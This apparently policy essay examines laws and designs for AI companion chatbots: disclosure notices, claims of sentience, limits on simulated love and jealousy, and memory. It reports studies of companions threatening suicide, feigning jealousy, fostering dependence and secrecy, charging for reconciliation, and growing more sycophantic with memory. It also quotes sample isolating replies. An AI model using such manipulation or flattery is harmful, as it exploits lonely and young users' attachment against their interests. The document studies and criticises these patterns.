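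Having a separate, neutral voice briefly interrupt the call to say that the companion is a machine avoids both problems. The operator should also test the few minutes of conversation after the notice, because a persona that jokes about it or apologises for it can cancel its effect.

### A four-hour call under each law

Suppose Mara's first conversation of the day is a voice call with Theo that runs from 7 pm to 11 pm without a break. Ben, who is 15, separately does the same, and the operator knows his age. The table lists what each law would require if it applied to the call.

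| Law | Mara, an adult | Ben, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, until 31 December 2026 | A notice only if Theo would mislead a reasonable person | Disclosure, sensibly at 7 pm; a reminder by 10 pm that Theo is AI and that Ben should take a break |
| SB 243 as amended, January to June 2027 | As above | Same as for Mara |
| Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | SB 243's notice only, if the operator has determined that she is an adult | By default the call ends at 8 pm; if a parent lifts the limits, a notice and periodic repeats |
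| New York's 2025 law | 7 pm and by 10 pm | 7 pm and by 10 pm |
| China's Interim Measures | Notice that Theo is AI, at no set time; a reminder of time spent once the call passes 9 pm; an AI reminder if she shows signs of dependence | The same, plus optional "reality reminders" in a mode for minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | One notice by her first ever interaction, unless obvious | The same |

If Mara had chatted with Theo at breakfast and received a notice then, New York would require only the notice due by 10 pm. If the call ran past 11 pm, China would require a second reminder of how long she has been talking, which need not mention that Theo is a machine. For Ben's call, New York's S9051B leaves the 2025 notices in place, adds no new ones, and restricts what Theo may say between them.

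One schedule could meet all the fixed times for adults. At 7 pm and 9 pm, the operator would play a spoken notice that Theo is an AI, and the second notice would also include the time spent. For Ben, the operator could repeat the notice halfway through each permitted hour.

The phrase "at least every three hours" lets operators send a reminder early. If Mara's next reminder is due by 10 pm and she starts to talk about her mother's death at 9.50 pm, an operator that waits until 10 pm will interrupt her at a bad moment. One that looks for a pause from 9 pm onwards can send the reminder while she is discussing what to cook tomorrow. But it can't postpone the reminder past 10 pm, even if no good moment comes.

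### Claims to be human, alive or able to feel

A notice that the companion is a machine is of little use if its messages claim otherwise five minutes later. New York and California directly restrict claims of being human when the user is a child, though in different terms.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), signed in October, covers outputs suggesting that the companion is human, alive or "experiences human emotions", even as a fictional character. It also covers features that are deceptive about the companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The test for deception includes the effect on "credulous and unthinking minors", so an operator can't defend itself by arguing that a sensible teenager would not have been deceived. Adam's Law, as published by GovBuddy, requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to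 be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

The difference between suggesting and claiming affects how the two laws treat ordinary replies. "I was worried about you" suggests a human emotion, so it would probably break New York's rule. In California, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the companion was implicitly claiming a capacity for emotion. "I'm only a program, but I do feel something when we talk" plainly violates California's rule. In New York, an operator might argue that the feeling was not a human one, but the state's ban on deception about sentience would probably still apply. New York's wording clearly covers "I'm alive in here", while California's doesn't mention being alive.

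Neither ban protects adults once the operator has established their age by an accepted method. New York's 2025 notice doesn't prevent a companion from telling them "I'm not human, but I love our evenings and I feel lonely when you go" either, because that is consistent with a statement that no human is present. A false claim to be human is riskier for the operator. If Theo tells Mara that he is a man typing from a flat in Leeds, the operator can no longer easily argue that nobody could be misled, and SB 243's duty to give a notice may arise after all.

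Neither SB 243 nor the 2025 New York law specifies what a persona must say when an adult asks whether it is human. A sound design would treat the question as sincere unless the context clearly shows otherwise. If a user named Mara sets up a detective story, a suspect in it can deny being a robot. But if she stops and types, "Wait, is there actually someone there?", the companion should leave the story and tell her there isn't. Interrupting a scene unnecessarily does less harm than deceiving someone who wanted the truth. Users who ask for uninterrupted role-play should still be able to get a true answer.

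Questions about a companion's feelings are harder to answer because people disagree about machine consciousness. Luccioni and Marcus, in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, hold that language models aren't even slightly sentient, and that people who think otherwise are crediting them with a mental life they lack. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a machine could have it in principle. Others think it requires a living body.

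A companion's statements about its feelings are very weak evidence of whether it has any. A model trained on human writing can produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it feels anything, and a developer can train the same model to affirm or deny having feelings.

A developer can therefore have the companion answer honestly without settling whether an AI can feel. Theo might tell an adult, "I'm an AI, and Theo is a character. I wasn't sitting here waiting for you. People disagree about whether an AI could ever feel anything, but my saying that I feel something wouldn't show that I do." The second sentence addresses the belief most likely to affect what Mara does next. She might stay up, for example, because she thinks he has been alone all day.

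Giving the third answer to a child in New York is risky, because S9051B treats the companion's non-sentience as a fact, and an answer that leaves the matter open could count as deceptive. California's ban on claims is easier to satisfy, because admitting uncertainty isn't claiming to be conscious. In both states a safer answer for Ben would be, "I'm a computer program. I'm not alive, and I don't have human feelings." A developer who is unsure about machine consciousness can still give that answer honestly, since even people who think machines might have experiences seldom expect those experiences to be human. Neither law requires a companion to volunteer a theory of consciousness.

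### What an AI label changes

In experiments on labels, researchers usually give people a message, vary whether they believe a human or an AI wrote it, and ask how it made them feel. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises one experiment in which people felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but the advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written the reply. When both kinds of reply were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard. Disclosing that a companion is a machine may therefore remove its advantage over human replies while still leaving users feeling heard.

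*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labeled each one as human or AI. Participants still rated the replies labeled human as more empathetic. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

Labels affect how much people trust advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compares advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI, with roughly 350 people seeing each label. People rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice by 0.27 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.42) and more reliable by 0.28 SD, but no easier to understand. Adding a human to the AI label made no difference to these ratings, so an operator may not be able to soften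 its disclosure by mentioning human supervision.

An effect of 0.27 SD is modest. If one person sees the human label and another sees the AI label, the first will give the higher empathy rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Personal detail can affect people more than a label saying that a machine wrote the text. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* tested how much empathy people felt towards stories written by ChatGPT. When the system retrieved a story from an existing stock, telling participants that ChatGPT had written it lowered their average empathy from 3.83 to 3.62. When ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to the participant's own, the average was 4.30 without the label and 4.02 with it. The labelled story written for the participant therefore still scored higher than the unlabelled one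 from stock. This suggests that a companion with a detailed memory could stay compelling under a permanent label, although the scores come from separate groups and empathy for a story isn't attachment to a companion.

Individuals also react differently to knowing that they are talking to a machine. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found the chatbot annoying because it was a chatbot, while another recognised it as a bot and still felt that it "was trying to be understanding".

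These results are a reason to require notices by law. If a label makes replies seem less empathetic and less reliable, an operator that competes on how its companion makes people feel has an incentive to hide it. But the experiments give little guidance on reminders. Their participants learned something from the label because they could otherwise have believed that a human wrote the words. Mara has known that Theo is a machine since she installed him, so she learns nothing new from her thousandth notice. None of these experiments followed companion users for weeks to see whether reminders weakened their attachment.

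### Whether reminders can do harm

Many companion users already know they are talking to software, but some still respond to it as they would to a person. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in data from De Freitas and his colleagues, about 11% to 20% of users explicitly said goodbye before leaving. After long conversations on some apps, more than half did. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people gave these conversations emotional significance while knowing they were artificial. Some looked forward to talking to the AI in place of human company.

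Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, go further in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), arguing that the reminders themselves may cause harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying that it "would be a mistake to assume" that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

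They also describe two ways reminders could backfire. People confide more readily in something they believe can't judge them, and confiding builds attachment, so reminding Mara that Theo isn't human could lead her to confide more and grow more attached to him. Reminders could also hurt people who turned to a companion because nobody else was available, by telling them again that nobody is there. The Independent describes this as adding to whatever distress made the person start the conversation.

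In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo discusses a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo raises the graver possibility that stressing the gap between the user and the companion could strengthen such a wish. One message can't show that a reminder played any part in a death, but it is a good reason not to send automatic reminders to someone in crisis.

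The two researchers would keep reminders. They expect the risk to depend on the subject of the conversation, and want research into when to send a reminder. According to WUWM (2026), they also caution against building reminders into the conversation. This is another argument for keeping the notice out of the persona's voice.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supported the 2025 notices, told BTPM that users know a companion is an AI but "start to treat it like it is a human" (*NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*, 2025). On his account, the notices slow the growth of attachment by reminding users of something they know but have stopped thinking about. People do lose track of what they know, as when they cry at a film, but it is unclear whether a sentence every three hours is enough to counter that. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre expresses doubt that even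 better-designed warnings will overcome the tendency to see chatbots as people.

Bores and his critics predict opposite effects from the same notice, and neither has tested their prediction. The Laestadius and Campos-Castillo paper is an opinion piece, so it supports a trial more than repeal. An operator could randomly assign existing users to a notice at the start only, a neutral reminder every three hours, or a reminder timed for calm moments. Researchers would then measure distress within minutes of a notice, and attachment and contact with friends over three months. A large operator has enough users to detect even a small difference. The researchers would have to analyze the loneliest users separately, because an average could hide harm to them.

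A fourth group could get a message that also mentions other people. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier paper whose title reports that "reminders of social connection can attenuate anthropomorphism". Mara might hear, "Theo is an AI. Is there anyone you'd like to ring tonight?" The question would point her towards Ana, whereas a bare notice only takes something away. But it could be crueller than a bare notice for someone with nobody to ring, so it needs testing as much as the other messages.

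Until such trials exist, the evidence favours telling users clearly at the start that the companion is a machine, and answering truthfully whenever they ask. Both can correct a false belief with little downside. The case for frequently reminding adults who already know is weaker. Where the law requires these reminders, operators can keep them short and neutral, and avoid showing them when a user is distressed.

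### Which harms a notice can prevent

A notice helps when a person would act differently on learning that no human is there. A man who meets "Elena" on a messaging service and thinks she is human may spend months planning a visit, turn down other dates and send her presents. A clear statement at the start would let him decide whether he wants this relationship with a machine. Many people would decide against it. Participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* tended to choose a human when given the choice, even though they rated the AI's empathy more highly. Hiding that Elena is a machine would take that choice away from the man, which would be wrong even if he felt better not knowing.

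The same statement changes almost nothing for Mara. She knows that Theo is software and rings her sister less anyway, because he is warm, remembers everything and always agrees with her. To change that, the operator would have to alter how Theo behaves.

Regulators should therefore be wary when an operator offers its notices as a defence. A year of daily reminders would show that Mara knew she was talking to a machine, but not that she knew how the operator had trained Theo to keep her talking, or that she had freely chosen the result.

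## Limiting simulated love, exclusivity and need

To change how Theo behaves, his operator has to decide which parts of a relationship he may imitate. The limit should cover false claims that bear on a user's real decisions. A rule against everything that resembles affection would also prohibit "I hope the interview goes well", while a rule against only sexual content would permit "Ana has never really understood you."

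### How each behaviour affects a user's choices

Warmth doesn't cross that line by itself. If Theo wishes Mara luck before an interview, her choices aren't restricted. Role-play that she asked for also leaves her free, as long as she can stop it. Suppose she sets up a wartime romance in which Theo plays a pilot who swears he can't live without her. The pilot's despair is part of the premise she wrote, so it gives her no reason to stay up past midnight.

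A companion that declares love outside a story can make a user feel she owes something in return. Mara may not quite believe Theo when he says he loves her, yet still feel that cancelling her subscription would be unkind. When he tells her that nobody understands her as he does, he lowers her expectations of talking to her sister Ana. Mara can't check his claim either, because Theo knows only what she has told him about Ana.

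If Theo says he needs Mara, leaving him seems like hurting someone. If he acts jealous, seeing other people becomes harder, because she must either reassure him after an evening out or hide it from him. Keeping the relationship secret hides it from people who might notice that something is wrong, and for a child those are often the only people who can step in. Discouraging other relationships works more slowly and may do the most damage. Theo wasn't the best company Mara had when she began talking to him, but after a year of turning down invitations, he may be.

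### What 16 young adults described

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied how companions behave in actual romances. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. The interviews averaged 66 minutes. Thirteen of the participants then shared chat log extracts in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Most participants used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, but six had formed their relationship with a general-purpose assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok).

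The researchers sorted the behaviours they found into three groups and called the first "manufacturing intimacy". Companions pushed for a closer relationship than the user had proposed. One woman's romance began when a chatbot thanked "my human partner" at the end of an essay. She asked what it meant, and it replied "would you be willing?" Companions also invented lives that matched their users' own. When an autistic participant complained about his family, his companion said its family had seemed to hate its autism too. He thought such conversations were worth the $40 he paid. Another companion directed a lonely traveller to a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she found, and said it had eaten there on a business trip.

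Chen and Hiniker use the term "fostering co-dependency" for companions that ask for care, promise to be always available and ask follow-up questions that keep a conversation from ending. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it answered that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He began asking what was worrying it instead. Another participant had to swear each morning that she loved her companion, who kept asking whether she was there only because he met some need of hers.

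The last group, "violating relational boundaries", covers possessiveness, unwanted sexual content and provoked arguments. One companion told a woman to change her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another kept turning conversations towards sex after the user objected, and told her that sexuality was part of its nature. A third blocked its user whenever they quarrelled. Making up with it used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

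One woman's account shows how a companion's simulated jealousy can change a user's behavior. Her companion reacted badly to news of her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited his city, her phone showed notifications asking why she was with a person instead of the companion. She knew the companion was software, but she still changed what she told it about her life to avoid such reactions.

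Chen and Hiniker call these designs relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define them as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that people act in the product's interests and against their own. Older dark patterns mostly rely on haste or inattention, as when a website hides the button for declining an offer. A companion that starts a quarrel relies on a good trait, the user's willingness to make up. An auditor can apply the definition without settling whether the user believed the companion was real, because the test is whose interests the user's response served.

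A sample of 16 people can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. One of the 16 participants reported a suicide threat. Even if the researchers had drawn the sample at random from all such users, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. Instead, they recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, partly by approaching people who had posted publicly about their companions, and participants chose which extracts to share. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so it can't show how these relationships affected anyone's loneliness or later romances.

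It is also weak evidence of what companies intended, although Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to" hold on to their users. Another user had written the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character who has a mental illness in the original novel. The model may have been portraying that character faithfully. The operator is still responsible for what the companion told a frightened 21-year-old, but the remedy would be a rule that overrides personas. If a companion clings to users because its training rewards clinging, the operator would need to change the reward instead.

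### Where the laws draw the line

New York, California and China all restrict some of this behaviour. In the table, the New York and California rules apply mainly to children.

| Behaviour | New York S9051B | Adam's Law | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as a friend or teacher | Prohibits stating or implying a personal, professional or authority relationship | Permits | Permits |
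| Romance | Prohibits, as a personal relationship | Prohibits expressing or simulating romantic interest | Prohibits virtual partners and relatives for minors; permits them for adults |
| Claiming unique understanding | Probably prohibits, as an implied relationship | Prohibits claims that rest on a "special or unique relationship" | Prohibits if it induces dependence or damages relationships |
| Neediness and jealousy | Prohibits emotional appeals | Prohibits encouraging reliance for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Prohibits inducing dependence, and manipulation that leads to harmful decisions |
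| Secrecy | Prohibits encouraging it | Prohibits encouraging a child to conceal use | No specific rule |
| Discouraging other contact | Prohibits encouraging self-isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or appropriate adults | Prohibits discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult | Prohibits damaging real relationships |

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes furthest. It has no exception for role-play that a teenager requests, and its ban on authority roles would cover a history tutoring chatbot that began a sentence with "As your teacher". It also prohibits unprompted questions about a user's feelings that go beyond a direct response. If Ben, who is 15, writes "I'm dreading this test", the chatbot can respond to that feeling. If he asks for help with quadratic equations at 3 am, it can't ask whether he is all right, though a good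 teacher would. The attorney general may issue regulations prohibiting other features that simulate companionship.

Adam's Law lets a chatbot be a child's friend, provided it doesn't act as a romantic partner, claim a special bond or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. A California State Senate press release describes liability for manipulative outputs that "promote isolation from friends and family", but the final text published by GovBuddy contains no clause that broad. A companion that told a child "Your friends are boring, stay in with me" would break the law only if a court decided that the remark encouraged emotional reliance or discouraged the child from taking a break.

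China's Article 8 protects adults as well as children, but its wording has been read in different ways. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists excessively catering to users, inducing dependence and undermining real relationships as alternatives, any of which breaks the rule. Just Security reads excessive catering as a violation only when it leads to dependence or damages relationships. Latham & Watkins summarises a separate provision as forbidding providers to design services that replace real social interaction or control users' psychology. Adults in China may therefore have virtual spouses, but providers must consider how much of a user's life the relationship takes up.

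Just Security found no dedicated statute of this kind covering adults in the United States. Oregon and Washington restrict specific manipulative tactics, including messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors.

### From a written policy to a reply

The companies that make the underlying models have their own policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers both ChatGPT and the models that other businesses rent. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI employee Jason Wolfe, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described it as avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI placed the section at the root level, so neither a business building on the model nor its users could switch it off. OpenAI's separate principles for under-18s commit the model to encouraging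 offline relationships.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This matters for companions because a suicide threat is obviously wrong, but other remarks are harder to judge. In Chen and Hiniker's study, for example, a companion encouraged a young woman to go out and talk to people, then added "But until then, you always have me."

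Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This standard is kinder than a ban on reliance but harder to apply, because nobody can tell from a single reply what a user would endorse.

Companion companies' rules can be much blunter. Just Security reports that the minors' mode on Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. If Ben turns the mode on, he can't have a virtual girlfriend there. The mode doesn't protect adults, and one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that during a classroom role-play, her Maoxiang companion obsessed over a male student sitting beside her.

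An operator needs a policy specific enough that two people would judge the same reply the same way. For Theo it might read: "Don't compare yourself favourably with the user's friends or relatives. When the user complains about someone, respond to what happened and don't comment on the person's character. If the user describes violence or control, say plainly that it is dangerous and help them reach someone safe. These rules override the persona." The third rule is needed because a companion trained never to criticise a partner could otherwise persuade an abused woman to go home.

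The next step is training, which can have unintended effects. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* explains that a model's behaviour reflects both what its developers decided and how those decisions generalise, which can be in ways they didn't intend. If every rejected reply is affectionate and every preferred reply is dry, the model will probably learn to be dry. The developer should instead write pairs in which both replies are equally warm and only one disparages Ana.

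In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise when someone was treating ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people. Search Engine Journal reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. The figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews of what the model wrote, and does not show whether users had more contact with other people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for later models.

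The last stage is an output check, in which a second model reads each reply before the user sees it. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is isolating, and the checker catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, it will flag 90 of the 100 isolating ones and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged replies will be harmless. If the operator blocks them all, the companion will sometimes go silent when it would have said something kind. Sending flagged replies back for rewriting does much less harm when the checker is wrong.

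The checker should also assess replies together. "I'm here if you want to talk" is harmless on a bad evening. But if the companion says it fifty times in a month, each time after Mara mentions an invitation, it is discouraging her from going out, even though each message would pass the check on its own.

### Three replies rewritten

Mara reports that her sister Ana has cancelled dinner again. An isolating reply from Theo would be, "Ana has never understood you. I'm the only one who does." A supportive reply could be, "That's three times since March, so no wonder you're fed up. Did she say why?" The supportive reply keeps the sympathy and the remembered detail, but leaves out the judgment of Ana, for which Theo has no evidence, and the comparison that favors him. If Mara doesn't know why Ana cancelled, she would naturally ask her.

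On Wednesday Mara mentions that she is going to the quiz with a man from work. An isolating reply would be "Thursday's our night. What does he give you that I can't?" Theo could instead write, "A quiz with a colleague. Brave. I hope there's no geography round." This keeps the dry humor his persona requires and doesn't make Mara defend her evening. It also ends without a question, so she can put her phone down. Chen and Hiniker point out that people in loving relationships don't finish every remark by asking for another.

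Ben tells his companion that he has felt awful for weeks and that his father keeps asking who he is texting. Replying "Don't tell him about us, he'd only make you stop" would isolate Ben and break the law in New York and California. A better reply is "Feeling awful for weeks is a good reason to tell someone. You don't have to hide these chats from your dad, and you could start by showing him what you just wrote. If talking to him isn't safe, try a school counsellor or another adult you trust." This reply drops "us", which implies a relationship. Its last sentence is there in case his father is the reason he feels awful. Adam's Law expressly allows a companion to give children information about abuse and neglect.

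### Does vague wording catch ordinary kindness?

In New York it probably does, because even "I'm here to listen" could imply a personal relationship. The objection is much weaker against the bans on secrecy and self-isolation. A chatbot could breach the secrecy ban innocently, for example by telling a girl to hide their chat about her mother's surprise party, but a prosecutor is unlikely to pursue such a case.

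Legislators also face objections when they write more precise rules. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law as too prescriptive while it was still a bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A longer list of requirements gives companies more to do, but it also makes clear when they have complied. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), a Chinese law article, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin recommend that China define its core concepts by combining a general description with a list. The same method would suit a rule on exclusivity if the list included permitted replies as well as prohibited ones. For example, a regulator could list "You have me as well as your friends" as permitted and "You don't need friends, you have me" as prohibited, so that operators would have less to guess.

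### May adults choose a fictional romance?

Adults should be able to have simulated romantic relationships with AI companions. An adult who wants a virtual husband harms nobody by having one, and may find comfort, practice at saying difficult things or a good story. Some people seek out what others find offensive. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study picked Kindroid because it would produce explicit images. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised trial in which relationships with AI companions drew some people's time and energy away from other people. For adults, that is a reason to publicise the finding but not to ban the relationships, since other pursuits that can take time and energy from a marriage, such as marathon training, are not banned.

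But respect for choice also counts against much of what the 16 participants described. The woman whose companion kept returning to sex had decided he should stop, and the woman threatened with suicide had decided to leave. An operator can't defend overriding a user's decisions by saying she was free to make them.

The difficult case is an adult who asks for a jealous or needy partner. Some users want a relationship that runs all day, and would find a lover who is possessive only in designated scenes unsatisfying. The operator can give them most of what they want. Theo may sulk inside a story about a rival, but he shouldn't send Mara a jealous notification while she is out with a real man, or charge her $4.99 for forgiveness. His jealousy would then affect her evening and her bank balance, which were never meant to be part of the story. This limit spoils the illusion a little, and some customers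 will resent it.

The US Federal Trade Commission has dealt with false affection in business before. It sued the dating company Match Group over messages that used fake admirers to sell subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker report that Match became subject to a permanent order restricting deceptive advertising and requiring easier cancellation. Adults were free to look for love on the site, but that did not excuse inventing admirers for them. An AI companion's declaration of love is harder to call deceptive when the customer asked for a romance, but selling a paid upgrade with the promise that "he'll finally be able to love you back" looks rather like using fake admirers to sell subscriptions.

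### Could a colder companion hurt lonely people?

Limiting a companion's simulated affection could hurt lonely users, particularly if the change is sudden. A man whose companion has said goodnight to him for two years and now recommends that he "seek support from friends and family" may reasonably feel that he has been dropped. Making companions colder is also not proven to help. Kirk and colleagues found no average difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models, and lonely people might still miss the warmth.

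Designers should limit what a companion claims and asks for, but leave its tone alone. None of the three rewritten replies is cold. Suggestions about contacting other people should fit the user's circumstances. Mara has a sister, so Theo can ask about Ana. But telling a housebound widow every evening to ring a friend doesn't help if her friends have died. Her companion could mention a telephone befriending service once, offer to help her call it, and then go back to discussing the garden. An operator that has to change an existing companion should warn users beforehand and keep the character's name, humour and shared history.

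### Limits that suit adults

A few limits can apply to users of any age because they remove nothing a user could sensibly want outside a story. A companion should not threaten to harm itself if someone leaves, continue sexual content after the user refuses, or make its affection depend on payment. It also should not urge a person to hide the relationship or give up friends, though it should still help someone get away from an abuser. It should claim to need the user only in fiction the user has requested, and the user should be able to end that fiction with one plain sentence.

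Romance, declarations of love within it, opinions and unprompted questions about feelings can stay available to adults who want them. For Mara, "You've been quiet since Sunday, is something wrong?" may be the most useful thing Theo writes all week. Operators could start new companions as friends and let users choose romance, which would prevent uninvited proposals like those several of Chen and Hiniker's participants received. The companion could match the level of intimacy the user shows, as they recommend, and never raise it first.

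Some adults are much easier to manipulate than others. Dong and Wang propose that China's rules consider mental state as well as age when identifying vulnerable people. That would cover a depressed 40-year-old man, whom the present categories miss. But it would also require operators to judge their customers' mental health from intimate conversations, which would show them who is most fragile and therefore easiest to sell to. Applying the short list of limits to every adult protects him without a diagnosis.

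## Deciding what the companion may remember

An operator may hold enough information to diagnose its users even if it never tries to. Over a year of evening conversations, Mara has told Theo about her insomnia, her quarrels with Ana and her mother's death. Memory rules limit how much of this he can use in tonight's conversation, and their effect depends on where the software stores the information.

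### Where the software keeps what it knows

The simplest place for a companion to keep memories is the conversation itself. Each time the model replies, it receives the text of the chat so far, up to a limit called the context window, which in some models now exceeds a million tokens (fragments of words). In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) followed 38 students who averaged about 34,000 tokens each in two weeks of ordinary chatbot use. At that rate, a million-token window would hold more than a year of conversation, so a companion may need no separate memory for someone who never opens a new chat.

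When Mara opens a new chat, the companion can use saved summaries, such as its note that Ana cancelled in March. The operator may also make old chats searchable. Software turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looks for old messages with similar numbers. "I can't face Sunday" might retrieve something Mara wrote about her mother's funeral, though the two messages share almost no words.

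*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how people configure companions, found that some systems keep only what the user said, while others also build a profile from what the software inferred about the user and the relationship. One system, Miru, has instructions to note the user's emotional triggers and habits. Mara can check a note that Ana cancelled dinner against her own memory, but she never said that she "fears abandonment", so she can't check that note the same way.

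Designers also decide what a companion forgets. In a memory component called Ombre Brain, memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled, so it would keep Mara's worst night longer than her ordinary ones. Faded memories go to an archive and can still be recovered.

### Attachment, persuasion and the cost of leaving

People who use companions often describe memory as part of why the relationship feels real. Participants in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) confided more as their companions showed that they remembered, and saw confiding as a way to get better conversations. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees felt that her companion genuinely cared because he would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier. A user in Guo, He and Quan's *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) felt more immersed when her companion remembered things unprompted.

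These accounts come from people who chose to use companions, and we can't use them to separate the effect of memory from that of warmth or flattery. Kirk and colleagues randomised memory and found no effect on emotional or social health, but their participants had short weekday chats for a month, which may not have produced much worth remembering.

Memory could also make persuasion more precise. A stranger trying to sell Mara another year's subscription would have to guess what might move her, but Theo could write, "You told me after the funeral that you can't bear another ending." Jain and colleagues tested part of this by asking two models to infer participants' politics from their chats. The guesses were rated at least somewhat accurate by 45% of participants with Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% with GPT 4.1 Mini. When a model inferred someone's politics accurately, its explanations of policy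 matched that person's views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The study did not measure whether the closer match changed anyone's mind.

A shared history also makes a companion harder to replace. A bereaved participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had a chatbot whose stored memory included interactions with the person who had died, and found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned that person. Switching apps could mean losing that memory. Users can rebuild a character elsewhere, and one of Guo and colleagues' interviewees had been attached to the same character for six or seven years across several products. But copying a character's description is much easier than copying years of conversation.

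### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They took ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked five models for advice. Each model answered with no background, with a participant's chats, or with a memory profile drawn from those chats. Another model counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done something wrong.

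| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with actual chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

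A memory profile would raise the share of cases in which Gemini sides with the user from three in ten to roughly three in four. However, the researchers paired the profiles with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. An operator can test this by giving its model the same profile with and without the instruction. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a model can have a profile without becoming more agreeable.

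Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini even when the added conversations contained nothing about the user, so the length of the text may have an effect of its own. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard many gibberish results. None of the students was using a companion app, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The findings are a reason to test a companion with its memory full, but they don't show how agreeable any current product is.

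There is less evidence that memory weakens safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Jain and colleagues cite a user who came to believe, over 300 hours of conversation, that he had discovered a mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Neither example separates the effect of memory from the effects of the chat's length or the user's state of mind. A better test would put the same risky request to a companion with an empty memory, a harmless memory and a memory full of earlier conversations on that subject.

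### Keeping, using and mentioning a memory

An accurate memory can still be unwelcome. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another asked for an iced drink, and the companion reminded them not to have anything cold, based on an old preference. Others complained that their companions ignored information they had deliberately supplied.

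The researchers therefore distinguish between permission to keep a fact, permission to use it in a particular situation, and permission to mention it. Mara may be glad that Theo avoids jokes about mothers in the week of the anniversary, but not want him to explain why.

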